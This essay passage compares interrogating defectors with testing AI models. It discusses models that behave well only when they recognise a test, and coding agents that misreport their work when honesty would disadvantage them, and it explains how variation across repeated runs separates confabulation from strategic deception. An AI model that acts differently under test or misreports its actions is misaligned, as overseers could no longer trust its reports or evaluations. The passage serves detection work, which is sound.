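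Both a defector and a model may behave differently when they think they are under suspicion. A defector usually knows that he is being questioned about his loyalty, but an engineer can try to make a model's test look like ordinary work. If the model doesn't recognise the test, the result is more informative than most interviews, but if it does, its good behaviour may show only how it acts in tests.

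An engineer can also learn more from inconsistency than a debriefer can, because he can find out what it depends on. If the coding agent's account varies between identical runs, the agent probably has no fixed answer, and confabulation becomes more likely. If the account changes with harmless differences in wording, the agent may be following cues in the question. If the account becomes false when honesty would put the agent at a disadvantage, and true again when the reader already has the log, strategic deception becomes considerably more likely. An agent that gives the same false report in all sixty runs could still be confused, or could be responding to an incentive present in every run.
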